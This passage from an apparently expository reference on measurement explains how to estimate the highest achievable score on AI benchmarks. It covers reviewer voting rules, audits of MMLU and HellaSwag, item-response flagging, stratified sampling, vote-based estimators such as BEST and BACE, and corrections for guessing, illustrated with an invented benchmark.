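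Reviewers should also discuss the item before giving their final verdicts. If each reviewer independently notices a real second answer 80% of the time, at least four of five will notice it only 74% of the time. A reviewer who overlooked the answer will usually accept it once a colleague explains the reasoning.

The table shows what might happen to the invented benchmark of 200 items if an option needed fewer votes to be acceptable and the second part of the rule stayed the same.

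| Votes needed | One defensible answer | Two | Three | Four | Miskeyed | Expected ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 150 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 85.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 131 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 79.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 97 | 57 | 30 | 14 | 2 | 69.5% |

The ceiling falls by 15.5 points although the questions stay the same. A looser rule makes a few more answer keys count as defensible, such as the Ash item's key when the margin is wide, but it adds a second defensible answer to many more items that seemed to have only one.

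Accepting an option on one reviewer's vote is too loose. The 150 clean items have 450 distractors. If each of five reviewers wrongly accepts a distractor 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 184 of the 450 will get at least one vote, about four will get at least three, and almost none will get four or more. But requiring all five votes would be too strict, because one reviewer's oversight could leave a good item with no defensible answer.

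Four of five is a reasonable default, though there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. The auditor should fix the rule before seeing any model's score, or they may be tempted to choose the one that makes a favourite model look close to perfect.

### What audits of MMLU and HellaSwag counted

The largest of these human audits is MMLU-Redux, in which Gema and colleagues published a verdict on each of 5,700 questions. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Fewer than a quarter of those questions have several correct answers.

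Their experts checked whether the question was clear, then whether the options were clear, then how many answers were correct, and finally whether the key was right, stopping at the first check an item failed. This works well for sorting errors, but it meant that nobody counted the defensible answers to the 2.47% of questions that were unclear or the 0.44% with unclear options. If each of these questions had two equally defensible answers, MMLU's ceiling would be about 1.5 points below the 97% or so that the other categories imply. An audit meant to estimate a ceiling should count the defensible answers to unclear items too.

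Three annotators also independently checked questions in five subjects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (again 1 for perfect and 0 for chance), was 0.96 in formal logic, where they could check a formula, but 0.64 in human sexuality, where they had to decide whether a question about behaviour was clear.

The share of faulty items in HellaSwag depends almost entirely on what counts as a fault. Chizhov and colleagues report that 85.1% of items have an implausible distractor and 68.6% have language errors in the distractors. They also cite an earlier review by Edwin Chen, who found errors in 36% of 300 items. None of these figures helps much in estimating the highest realistic score, because a badly written wrong answer makes an item easier without making a second answer right.

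HellaSwag's ceiling depends on the share of items with several correct options (8.0%) or the wrong key (1.1%). If no item has both faults, the ceiling is between 93% and 95%, depending on how many options are correct in the items with more than one. These rates come from one model's labels, but Chizhov and colleagues had two sets of people annotate a subsample and found that the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

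### Flagging items from models' answers

Reading thousands of items is slow, so several groups have looked for statistical signs of trouble in the answers that models give. Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability. Land and Bikel use a version called the four-parameter logistic model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

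Here θ is the test-taker's ability (not the earlier list of shares), b is the item's difficulty, and a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak test-taker succeeds with probability c and a very strong one with probability d, the upper limit. On a sound item with four options, c is about 0.25 and d is about 1, so a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds about 62.5% of the time, halfway between c and d.

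The upper limit, d, can't replace a count of defensible answers because it depends on which answers strong models choose. If they divide evenly between two defensible answers, d is 0.5, which is the item's contribution to the expected ceiling. If they nearly all choose the same answer, d is close to 1 when that answer is the key and close to 0 when it isn't.

Land and Bikel applied the model to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the ability of their 114 models from items on which better models generally did better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0. If the curve with d = 0 fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the key, and the item is suspect. Comparing the two fits ranks the items better than using the estimated d, which was above 0.999 for nearly two thirds of them.

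Among the 200 most suspect items, 95% of those that weren't a matter of taste had a wrong key. Ambiguous items tended to rank lower, which may be because of the formula. If models of every ability split evenly between two tied answers, each model has a 0.5 chance of matching the key. The formula can produce a nearly flat curve at 0.5 whether d is 0 or 1, so neither value fits better and the item doesn't stand out.

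Before applying the method, Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. They note that many of these had equivalent options or no clearly correct one. Removing them is reasonable in a search for wrong answer keys, but an audit of ambiguity should start with them.

The 95% precision figure has two limitations. First, GPT-5.4, a language model, judged which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments, so the figure measures agreement with a strong model more than with human experts. Second, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of several chatbot replies. Of the 874 items for which d = 0 fitted better, only 32 came from the 6,376 factual multiple-choice items.

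Six of those 32 were from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which two independent experts had to agree with the answer key. Land and Bikel treat the six as sound. Weak models answered them almost at random, while strong models tended to choose the same tempting wrong answer. Response data alone can't distinguish such questions from ones with a wrong key.

Reward models score replies, and developers use them to train other models. In the same data, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong keys in the benchmarks of chatbot replies, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which because its training data isn't public. When a model scores above the ceiling, it is useful to check how often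 it agrees with wrong keys, since knowledge of the subject would make it less likely to choose them.

Truong and colleagues make a simpler assumption, that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark can show about its ability. This implies that a model's chance of answering an item correctly is σ(θ − b), which depends only on the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. Models that answer one item correctly should therefore be more likely to answer the others correctly. An item on which good models do worse than bad ones violates this and should be reviewed. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and found real faults in up to 42 of the 50 (84%) per benchmark.

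Those faults include wrong keys and grading errors as well as ambiguity. In a separate check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with free-form answers, about 30 were faulty, but about 93% of the faults were in the grading, such as marking "$7.00" wrong when the reference answer was 7. A high rate of faults among flagged items may therefore be poor evidence of how many are ties. Truong and colleagues also found that each of their statistics did not flag some bad items that another flagged.

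In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced every distractor with the name of an unrelated city, which should make the answer obvious, and looked for items that three small models still got wrong. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks.

Of the 30 remaining failures, 15 were "all of the following except" questions, where a city name is also a correct answer, and in six others a city happened to fit the question. The other nine were worth acting on, three of them because the story allowed several continuations. Of the 373 items that also appeared in MMLU-Redux, human experts had marked nine as flawed. The test flagged two of those nine and none of the sound items.

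This test finds few ties because it removes the rival answer along with the other distractors. If the options for Ash were "accomplished", "Lisbon" and "Osaka", any model would choose the key, and the item would pass. A failure is good evidence that something is wrong with the question or the key, but a pass doesn't show whether another option was equally good.

Removing the keyed answer is also an unreliable way to find other defensible answers. When Song and Park replaced it with "No Answer", accuracy on MMLU fell from 60% to 17% because the models usually chose a distractor, even though most MMLU distractors are wrong.

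### Why flagged items are not a sample

Suppose a method flags 40 of the 200 items in the invented benchmark, and reviewers find that 32 of those 40 are ambiguous or miskeyed.

| Group | One defensible answer | Two | Three | Four | Miskeyed | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flagged items | 8 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 160 other items | 142 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| All 200 | 150 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.85 |

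Treating the flagged items as typical would give a ceiling of 49%, which is too low because the method chose those items for looking suspicious. Assuming that the other 160 are all clean would give 90%, which is too high because the method missed 18 faulty ones.

Real flagging methods can miss a similar proportion. In the audit by Land and Bikel, 81% of the 874 flagged items had a wrong key or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so roughly 550 of them had one of these problems, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. Someone who reviewed only the flagged items would miss over 40% of the problematic ones.

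Auditors often review only the items that a strong model got wrong. This biases the estimated ceiling upwards because the model gets some ties right by luck. An ideal test-taker misses 30 of the 200 items on average. Reviewers who judged those 30 perfectly but assumed that the other 170 had one defensible answer each would miss half of the two-way ties and put the ceiling at 90.5% instead of 85%.

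Checking the mistakes of ten models instead of one would help a great deal if the models guessed independently, since all ten would match the key on a two-way tie only about once in a thousand times. It helps much less if the models favour the same answers, because nobody will review a tie on which they all prefer the key, however many models there are.

The choice of model also affects the result. A ceiling based on one model's mistakes reflects that model's luck and preferences, so it is a poor standard for judging the same model's score. Reviewers who know that a strong model rejected the key may also try harder to find a defence for the model's answer.

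### Sampling from both groups

Flags are still useful for deciding where to look, provided that the audit also takes a random sample of the unflagged items. The auditor divides the benchmark into flagged and unflagged groups, draws items at random from each, and weights each group's average by its share of the benchmark:

ceiling = W₁ × x̄₁ + W₂ × x̄₂

W₁ and W₂ are the two groups' shares of all items, and x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average points per item in the two samples. Poor flags make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because every item has a known chance of selection.

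A benchmark of 2,000 items in the same proportions as the invented one would have 400 flagged and 1,600 unflagged items. If there is time to review 200, a simple random sample would estimate the ceiling with a standard error of 1.8 points. Reviewing 60 flagged and 140 unflagged items instead would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. A simple random sample would need about 350 items to match that.

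The best split makes each group's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its points per item, which a small pilot can roughly estimate. The flagged group is sampled at a higher rate because its items vary more, but most reviews still go to the unflagged group, which is four times as large.

If a sample takes the same number of questions from every subject, the overall rate should be weighted by subject size. Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions from each MMLU subject, although professional law has 1,534 questions and many other subjects have only about 100. They found that 39 of the 5,700 sampled questions, or 0.68%, had several correct answers. Weighting each subject by its size gives the 1.54% that they report, which is higher because such questions were unusually common in law.

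Law accounts for nearly four fifths of the weighted estimate, so the estimate depends largely on 11 questions. The 95% interval for sampling error is roughly 0.9% to 2.2%. A second audit with the same budget should include more law questions and fewer from the many subjects where the first audit found no ties.

The auditor should separate the flagged and unflagged items before the review starts, then mix the two samples and hide the flags, so that reviewers apply the same standard to every item. Even if reviewers find no faults in 140 unflagged items, up to about 2% of the unflagged group could still be faulty, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In the benchmark of 2,000 items, that would be about 34 unflagged items, enough to lower the ceiling by 0.9 points if all of them were two-way ties.

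## Estimating the ceiling from annotators' votes

Many benchmarks include several annotators' answers to each question but don't record which other options those annotators would have accepted. Asking new reviewers to mark every acceptable option would be better, but it takes time and money and isn't always possible. We can still estimate the ceiling from the existing votes. The main difficulties are that a few votes are a noisy measure of opinion and that annotators sometimes disagree because some of them are wrong.

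### Which label does the model have to match?

Suppose 60% of all the people who might have annotated an item would pick option A and 40% would pick option B. A model's highest possible expected score on that item depends on where the benchmark's label comes from.

| Source of the label | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| One annotator picked at random | 60% |
| Majority of 5 annotators | 68% |
| Majority of 101 annotators | 98% |
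| A question writer's key | Votes alone don't determine it |

If 60% of annotators choose A for an item, the best strategy is always to answer A. That matches a randomly chosen annotator's label 60% of the time. It matches a majority label whenever A wins the vote, which becomes nearly certain as the number of voters grows. The majority label doesn't show that people are still just as divided about the item.

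The ceiling is harder to estimate when the question's writer chose the key, because the votes are only a proxy for the writer's choice. If the writer chose the way a random annotator would, answering A would again be right 60% of the time. But if A and B are equally good, 60% of people pick A because it comes first, and the writer chose between them at random, then answering A would be right only half the time. The most direct evidence is how often the most popular answer matches the key. Palta and colleagues found that it did 89% of the time on Social IQa, so the best-guess ceiling there is probably at least about 89%.

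*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* gives separate ceilings for matching a random annotator, for matching the majority vote, and for models that report probabilities instead of picking an answer. Mixing them up can make a model look superhuman. For example, a model scored against majority labels can beat the 60% ceiling for matching a random annotator without being unusually good.

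All these figures are best-guess ceilings, since they assume that the model always picks the most popular option. If 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always answers A would match a random annotator 60% of the time, while one that answers in the same proportions as the annotators (probability matching) would do so 52% of the time. Two random annotators also agree 52% of the time, so the agreement rate between annotators is not a ceiling. Calculating the expected ceiling requires the number of defensible answers, which can't be determined from vote shares.

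### Why raw vote shares set the ceiling too high

Averaging each item's largest vote share gives an estimate of the ceiling for matching a random annotator, but this estimate is too high when there are few annotators.

If people are split 50/50 on an item and three of them annotate it, all three will agree a quarter of the time, making the largest vote share 100%. The rest of the time they will split two to one, making it 67%. The average largest share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%, although no model could match a random annotator more than 50% of the time. This estimate is 25 points too high because it uses whichever option happened to get the most votes in the sample as the oracle's answer.

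| True split | Average largest share, 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 50 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| 70/30 | 79.0% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| 90/10 | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.0% |

The largest vote share overestimates the ceiling most on items whose options are almost equally popular, which are the items that matter most here. The error also grows with the number of options. With four equally popular options and five annotators, the largest share averages about 50%, twice the true ceiling of 25%. Adding items narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the error, because each new item has the same bias.

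Ushio and colleagues prove that, with two options, raw shares never overstate the unavoidable error on average, so any bias is an underestimate. As the number of annotators, n, grows, the bias falls at least as fast as 1/n when one option is clearly ahead, but only as fast as 1/√n for an exact tie. The bias is at most 0.28 percentage points on their two-category version of the CIFAR-10 image set, which has about 50 votes per image and few close calls. It could be larger on a benchmark with three votes per item and many ties.

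### The BEST estimator

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) proposes a correction that uses all the items to interpret the votes on each one. Its dataset has 32,766 personal anecdotes from a Reddit forum, where members comment that the author, the other person, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or that they need more information. The median anecdote has eight votes, and many anecdotes divide opinion.

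The estimator, BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), gives the expected score of an oracle, an imagined predictor that knows what share of the whole community would choose each option but not how the annotators voted. The calculation has five steps.

1. Count the votes for each option on each item.
2. Fit a prior to all the items at once. The prior describes how the true shares vary from item to item, before one looks at the votes on any particular item.
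3. Combine the prior with each item's votes to get a posterior, which describes the shares that are still plausible for that item.
4. Draw a set of shares from the posterior, let the oracle answer with the largest, and score that answer against the item's label.
5. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores over all draws and items.

The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αⱼ for each option. If the αs are large, most items have similar shares. If they are well below 1, most items are close to unanimous. With A for the sum of the αs and N for the number of votes on an item, the probability of seeing Y₁, Y₂, … votes for the options is proportional to

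Γ(A)/Γ(N + A) × the product over options of Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ)/Γ(αⱼ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Fitting the prior means finding the αs that make the votes on all the items together as probable as possible. The posterior for an item is then another Dirichlet distribution, with αⱼ + Yⱼ in place of αⱼ, so the prior works like a few extra votes for every option.

With two options and three annotators, the calculation can be done by hand. Setting both αs to 1 makes every split equally likely in advance. After a 2–1 vote, the plausibility of a true share p for the leading option is proportional to p²(1 − p). The fraction of the area under this curve above p = 1/2 is 0.6875, which is the chance that the leading option is the more popular one, in which case the oracle matches the majority label. After a 3–0 vote, the curve is p³ and the chance is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 0.9375.

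| Vote | Raw share | Oracle matches this majority | Oracle matches a new annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.667 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.8125 |
| Average, if half the items are unanimous | 0.833 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |

The oracle gets less than a full point even when all three annotators agree, because three people can agree by chance on an option that most others would reject.

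A flat prior, with both αs equal to 1, implies that half the items will be unanimous. If 125 of 200 are, and neither option is favoured overall, the best-fitting αs are 1/2. The oracle's chance of matching the majority then rises to 0.71 after a split vote and 0.97 after a unanimous one, and the ceiling is 87%. Keeping the flat prior would have given 84%. If only 50 of the 200 were unanimous, as expected from coin flips, the fitted αs would grow without limit. The oracle would then match the majority half the time after any vote, which is correct for coin flips.

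Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, for which they knew the oracle's true score. For accuracy, the relative error was 0.1% when the votes resembled those on the anecdotes. It was 1.1% with only three annotators per item, and also when the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one. On a ceiling of 80%, a relative error of 1.1% is less than one percentage point. With three annotators, the error was 3.1% for macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones.

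Real votes may break the assumptions behind these results. BEST requires annotators to vote independently, but forum members can read other people's comments before writing their own. It also requires the number of votes to be unrelated to the verdicts, but a divisive story may well attract more comments. Most importantly, the simulated voters all reported their opinions accurately, whereas real voters may be careless, and a careless vote counts as a genuine view.

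### What three votes cannot distinguish

If 200 two-option items each receive three votes, very different populations of items would produce, on average, 170 unanimous items and 30 that split two to one.

| Explanation of the votes | Ceiling for matching a new annotator | Ceiling for matching the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 160 clear items and 40 exact ties | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Shares that vary smoothly, as BEST assumes | 93.0% | 95.4% |
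| 200 clear items, with slips in 5.3% of the votes | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| Raw shares taken at face value | 95.0% | 100% |

The raw shares give 100% for the majority because the majority label is defined as the most popular option in the vote. The gap is even wider for an ideal test-taker scored against a writer's key, who would get 90% if 40 items are exact ties and 100% if every item has one clear answer and the key is correct.

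The counts alone can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right, whatever the formula. BEST gives 95.4% for the majority because its prior favours the smooth explanation. If there are really 40 ties, that is 5.4 points too high, a much larger error than any in its accuracy simulations. A single Dirichlet prior is a bad fit for a benchmark with mostly clean items and some ties, like the invented one in this reference, when each item has only three votes.

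More annotators per item make it easier to tell exact ties from occasional slips on clear items. With five votes per item, 40 exact ties would produce about 25 votes of 3–2, while slips would produce about five. Spending the same budget on five votes for each of 120 items, instead of three votes for each of 200, may therefore be worthwhile even though it increases the sampling error.

### Direct estimates of the Bayes error

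The best-guess ceiling is 1 minus the Bayes error. For two options, *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error by averaging the probability of the less likely label over all items. This needs no prior or trained model, and it doesn't use the items themselves, which helps if they are private, such as medical records. If the probabilities are exact, the estimate is unbiased, and with 200 items it will be within 4.8 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

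The bias returns when vote shares replace exact probabilities. Ishida and colleagues show that it disappears if one also knows which option is truly more popular. On an item that splits 70/30 in favor of option A, the largest share among three annotators averages 79%, but A's share averages exactly 70% because A sometimes loses the vote and its share then falls below one half. On close items, however, nobody knows which option is more popular.

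The successor method by Ushio and colleagues suits a writer's key better because it doesn't treat an answer's vote share as its probability of being the key. It needs a vote share and one key for each item. The method uses isotonic calibration, which sorts the items by the share of votes for A, then replaces the shares with the non-decreasing sequence of numbers that fits the keys most closely. Suppose a set of 200 two-option items gave the following results.

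| Votes for A | Items | Items with A as the key | Error from raw shares | Error after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 50 | 5 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 50 | 20 | 33.3% | 40% |
| 2 of 3 | 50 | 30 | 33.3% | 40% |
| 3 of 3 | 50 | 45 | 0% | 10% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 16.7% | 25% |

The ceiling falls from 83.3% to 75%. In this example the share of items with A as the key rises steadily with the votes, so the calibrated numbers are those shares. If two neighbouring groups had been out of order, the method would have merged them.

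Even so, 75% is the best score for someone who sees only the votes. A test-taker who can read the items may do better. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example in which half the cases have one label, half have the other, and every case is perfectly clear. A calibrator that gives each case a probability of 0.5 is right on average, but it implies a 50% error when the true Bayes error is zero. Votes from people who knew nothing about the subject would likewise make a benchmark's ceiling look too low.

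The guarantee for isotonic calibration holds only if the votes correctly rank the items by how likely A is to be the key. In simulations without sampling noise, the estimates were almost exact as long as fewer than 2.5% of item pairs were in the wrong order. The guarantee weakens as the share of votes for A gets noisier, and with three annotators the noise in a single item's share can have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. So far, the theory also covers only two labels.

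Peer review provides a real example, with reviewers' scores as the votes and final decisions as the key. Ishida and colleagues calibrated the scores of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, against the final decisions. They estimate that even the best prediction would get between 6.8% and 9.6% of decisions wrong, depending on the year. This assumes that the decision-maker accepts each paper at random, with a probability set by its scores. If the decision-maker also reads the paper and has good reasons for the close calls, the decisions are more predictable than the estimate implies.

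The same team found the case described earlier, in which an image model made fewer errors than the estimated minimum because the labels and the votes came from different procedures. They first suspected that the model had overfit to the test images, but its error stayed below the estimate on a fresh set. When they scored the model against labels drawn at random from the votes, its error was about equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum. This check takes little effort and is worth running whenever a model beats a vote-based ceiling.

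### Testing an estimator on real data

On a real benchmark nobody knows the true ceiling, so it is hard to say which estimator is best. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding a known amount of noise. They replace a fraction ρ of the labels with random ones, which changes the ceiling in a predictable way. With k options:

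new ceiling = (1 − ρ) × old ceiling + ρ/k

If the best-guess ceiling on the invented four-option benchmark is 88%, replacing a fifth of the keys with randomly chosen options should lower it to 0.8 × 88% + 5% = 75.4%. If an estimator's result stays near 88%, it does not reflect the added noise.

The true ceiling remains unknown, but a good model's score narrows the range. Luck aside, if a model that has not seen the keys scores 80%, the original ceiling is between 80% and 100%, and the ceiling after the change is between 69% and 85%. Renggli and colleagues penalise an estimator whenever its estimate falls outside this range at any noise level. They acknowledge that the test is informative only if the model is strong, since a weak one leaves the range too wide for a bad estimator to fail. The test also cannot detect whether annotators misunderstood the questions, because it only checks how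 the estimator responds to added noise.

Ushio and colleagues used the test to compare ways of calibrating votes. Isotonic calibration was among the better methods on most of their datasets, while a method that sorts the shares into bins did well or badly depending on the number of bins.

### One dataset, many ceilings

The choice of estimator can determine whether a model seems to have room to improve. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* shows this on GoEmotions, with a method called BACE (Bias-corrected Affective Ceiling Estimation). GoEmotions has only 3.4 annotators per comment on average. With its labels grouped into seven categories, the estimated minimum error in predicting a random annotator's label was 0.258 from raw vote shares and 0.391 from NSB, an estimator designed for very small samples. These errors correspond to ceilings of 74% and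 61%. The classifier under study was right 61% of the time, which is 13 points below the first ceiling and level with the second.

The paper also reports what share of the classifier's error no model could remove. This was about 0.38 by the most cautious method, about 0.52 from raw shares, and between 0.90 and 1.03 from NSB and from a method similar to BEST. A share above 1 is impossible because the classifier would have made fewer errors than the minimum. The paper treats such a result as a sign that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score use different kinds of label.

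The share also depends on the classifier, because its denominator is the classifier's own error. With the same estimate of the minimum error, the share ranged from 0.73 for the weakest of five classifiers to 1.01 for the strongest. Reporting the ceiling itself avoids this problem.

Simulated data with a true minimum error of 0.261 show which way each method goes wrong.

| Estimator | Average error of the estimate, 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
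|---|---|---|
| Raw shares | −0.072 | −0.044 |
| Mixture of Dirichlet priors | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| NSB | +0.064 | +0.040 |

The mixture does best. It can describe a dataset in which most items are nearly unanimous and the others are badly split, which a single Dirichlet prior can't. But the simulated data came from the same family of mixtures that the method assumes, an advantage it may not have on real votes. Even with that advantage, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three annotators and 89% with five. The intervals from raw shares and from NSB never contained it in 100 simulated datasets, although the range between the two estimates always did.

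### Three precautions

BACE reports that range instead of a single figure. The range narrows with more votes. It was about 10 points wide on a four-category version of GoEmotions and about 5 points wide on BRIGHTER, a collection of emotional texts with an average of 8.5 annotators per text.

BACE also uses different annotators for the ceiling and for scoring the model. If the same annotators were used for both, the oracle's answer would be fitted to chance variation in the votes that score it, which would inflate its score. For the 70/30 item, if three annotators choose the oracle's answer and a fourth scores it, the oracle picks the popular option 78.4% of the time, and its expected score is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61%. Using the same three people for both gives 79%. The true ceiling of 70% lies in between, so comparing the two results roughly shows how much the small number of votes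 matters. However, splitting the annotators leaves fewer votes for each step, so an item with three votes has only two for the ceiling and one for scoring.

The remaining precaution is a model of careless labels. It assumes that annotator a reports a genuine judgment most of the time and a random label with probability εₐ:

probability that annotator a gives label y = (1 − εₐ) × p(y) + εₐ × ν(y)

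Here p(y) is the share of genuine judgments in favour of y on that item, and ν(y) is the chance that a careless annotator gives that label. The method can estimate both carelessness and ambiguity because each annotator labels many items. An annotator who often disagrees with everyone else is probably careless, and an item that divides reliable annotators is probably ambiguous.

With few votes per item, the method overestimates carelessness. In a simulation with as many annotators per item as GoEmotions, it estimated the average rate of careless labels at 0.375, when the true rate was 0.212. It still ranked the annotators by carelessness quite well. But removing the estimated noise and then using raw vote shares gave a minimum error of 0.216, far below the true 0.373. The resulting ceiling is too high, so it is safe to use only as an upper limit.

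The paper accepts a claim only if it holds under these cautious settings, at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, and with two different groupings of the emotions. The only claim about the classifier that passed was the one already mentioned, that at least about 33% of its error is unavoidable. This puts the ceiling for the seven-category version at no more than about 87%. The result doesn't show how much lower the ceiling might be, and it applies only to that dataset and to matching a randomly chosen annotator.

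### When disagreement isn't ambiguity

All these estimators assume that a divided vote means a doubtful item. To test this, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense.

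In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for certain inserts might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that the inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the first sentence implied the second. On review, all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected the reason given for that label.

| Labels that count | Total for 500 items | Labels per item | Illustrative ceiling |
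|---|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 878 | 1.76 | 62% |
| Labels whose own authors still accepted a reason | 749 | 1.50 | 75% |
| Labels with a reason that other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 86% |

The ceilings in the last column assume that every item has one or two valid labels and that, when there are two, the key is equally likely to be either. Some items had three labels, so the figures are approximate, but they show that a single round of checking can move the ceiling by more than most statistical corrections do. The annotators withdrew at least one label entirely on 37.6% of the items.

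The check by other annotators may reject some valid answers. Of the rejected reasons for answering "neither", 60% were rejected only by other annotators and not by the person who wrote them, and some of those may have been legitimate minority readings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore count a label as an error only when the annotators who gave it reject it themselves. They also drew the items from a collection chosen for its disagreements, so ordinary benchmarks should contain fewer such cases.

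*STABLEVAL* (2026) finds a similar gap on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies with about seven human judgments each. Annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of the replies, but after adjusting for each annotator's estimated reliability, the method classed just 8.2% as highly ambiguous. The remaining disagreement isn't all error, because a reply can be neither unanimous nor highly ambiguous. Still, the share of replies with divided votes is a poor estimate of the share of ties.

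On a test of knowledge, annotators may not know the answer. Suppose that 60% of them choose Sydney as the capital of Australia and 40% choose Canberra. A ceiling of 60% is correct for a model that has to match a random annotator, but too low for one that has to match the key, because the question has one right answer and an ideal test-taker knows it. Collecting more votes from the same kind of people would not correct this.

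Votes from experts, or from people who can look up facts as in an audit, would show whether annotators split on a question out of ignorance. When new votes are impossible, one can compare the votes of annotators who did well on undisputed items with the votes of those who did badly. An "I don't know" button also keeps some guesses out of the count.

Votes from several AI models may be a poor substitute for missing human votes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested this on two image datasets with many human labels per image. A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at between 0.24 and 0.55, and combining several models improved this only modestly. On some images, all the models agreed while the human votes were split. The match was better on the dataset whose training labels came from human majority votes, so models may reflect human disagreement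 more closely when trained on people's votes. Anyone who wants to use model votes to estimate a ceiling should first collect several human votes per item on a sample and check that the two agree.

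## Separating knowledge from guessing

A score of 82% on the invented benchmark includes both items the model understood and items it got right by luck. A test-taker who doesn't know the material guesses among all the options. One with partial knowledge rules out a distractor or two, like the borderline student in Nedelsky's method, and guesses among the rest. An ideal test-taker guesses only when several answers are defensible.

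The table gives the chance of matching the key on an item with four options.

| What the test-taker can do | Item with one defensible answer | Two-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rule out one distractor | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rule out two distractors | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rule out every indefensible option | 1 | 1/2 |

When a question has one defensible answer, a one-half chance of success is a sign of partial knowledge. When two answers are equally defensible, the same chance is a sign of complete understanding, because the test-taker has ruled out every indefensible option and can only guess which of the remaining two is scored as correct.

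### The classical correction for guessing

Suppose a test-taker either knows the answer to an item or guesses blindly. If it knows a share K of the items and every item has k options, its expected score is

score = K + (1 − K)/k

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use this equation with five options to simulate medical exams. Solving it for K gives the classical correction for guessing:

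K = (score − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

For a score of 82% with four options, K is 0.57/0.75 = 0.76.

Examiners often write the same correction as a penalty, R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. With four options, a blind guesser gets three answers wrong for each one it gets right, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right answer. The model at 82% has 164 right answers and 36 wrong. Subtracting 12 for luck leaves 152, or 76% of the benchmark. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the formula to a 1924 article by K. J. Holzinger.

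If everyone answers every item, correcting for guessing changes the scale but not the ranking. In simulations by Pink and colleagues, it also produced the same pass and fail decisions as plain scoring once they had converted the pass mark to the corrected scale.

The penalty for wrong answers can matter if test-takers may skip items, because a blind guess then gains nothing on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models under this rule on three benchmarks. The ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy, and the GPT models rarely skipped a question.

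The main criticism Kanzow and colleagues report is that real test-takers can have partial knowledge, rather than either knowing an answer or guessing blindly. Someone who can rule out only one distractor on every four-option item, and guesses among the rest, gets a third of the items right on average. The correction converts this to K = 1/9, as if they knew a ninth of the answers outright. Ruling out two distractors on every item gives K = 1/3.

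Wrong answers don't always come from guessing. Suppose a model knows 120 of 200 items and has a firm misconception about each of the other 80. It scores 60% without guessing, but the correction still subtracts about 27 correct answers as lucky guesses, which lowers the estimate of what it knows to 47%. This is a realistic worry for language models, since the ones Althoubi tested often repeated the same wrong answer when asked a question again.

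The correction for guessing also underestimates knowledge when items have tied answers. An ideal test-taker who understands every item averages 85% on the invented benchmark, which the correction converts to 0.80.

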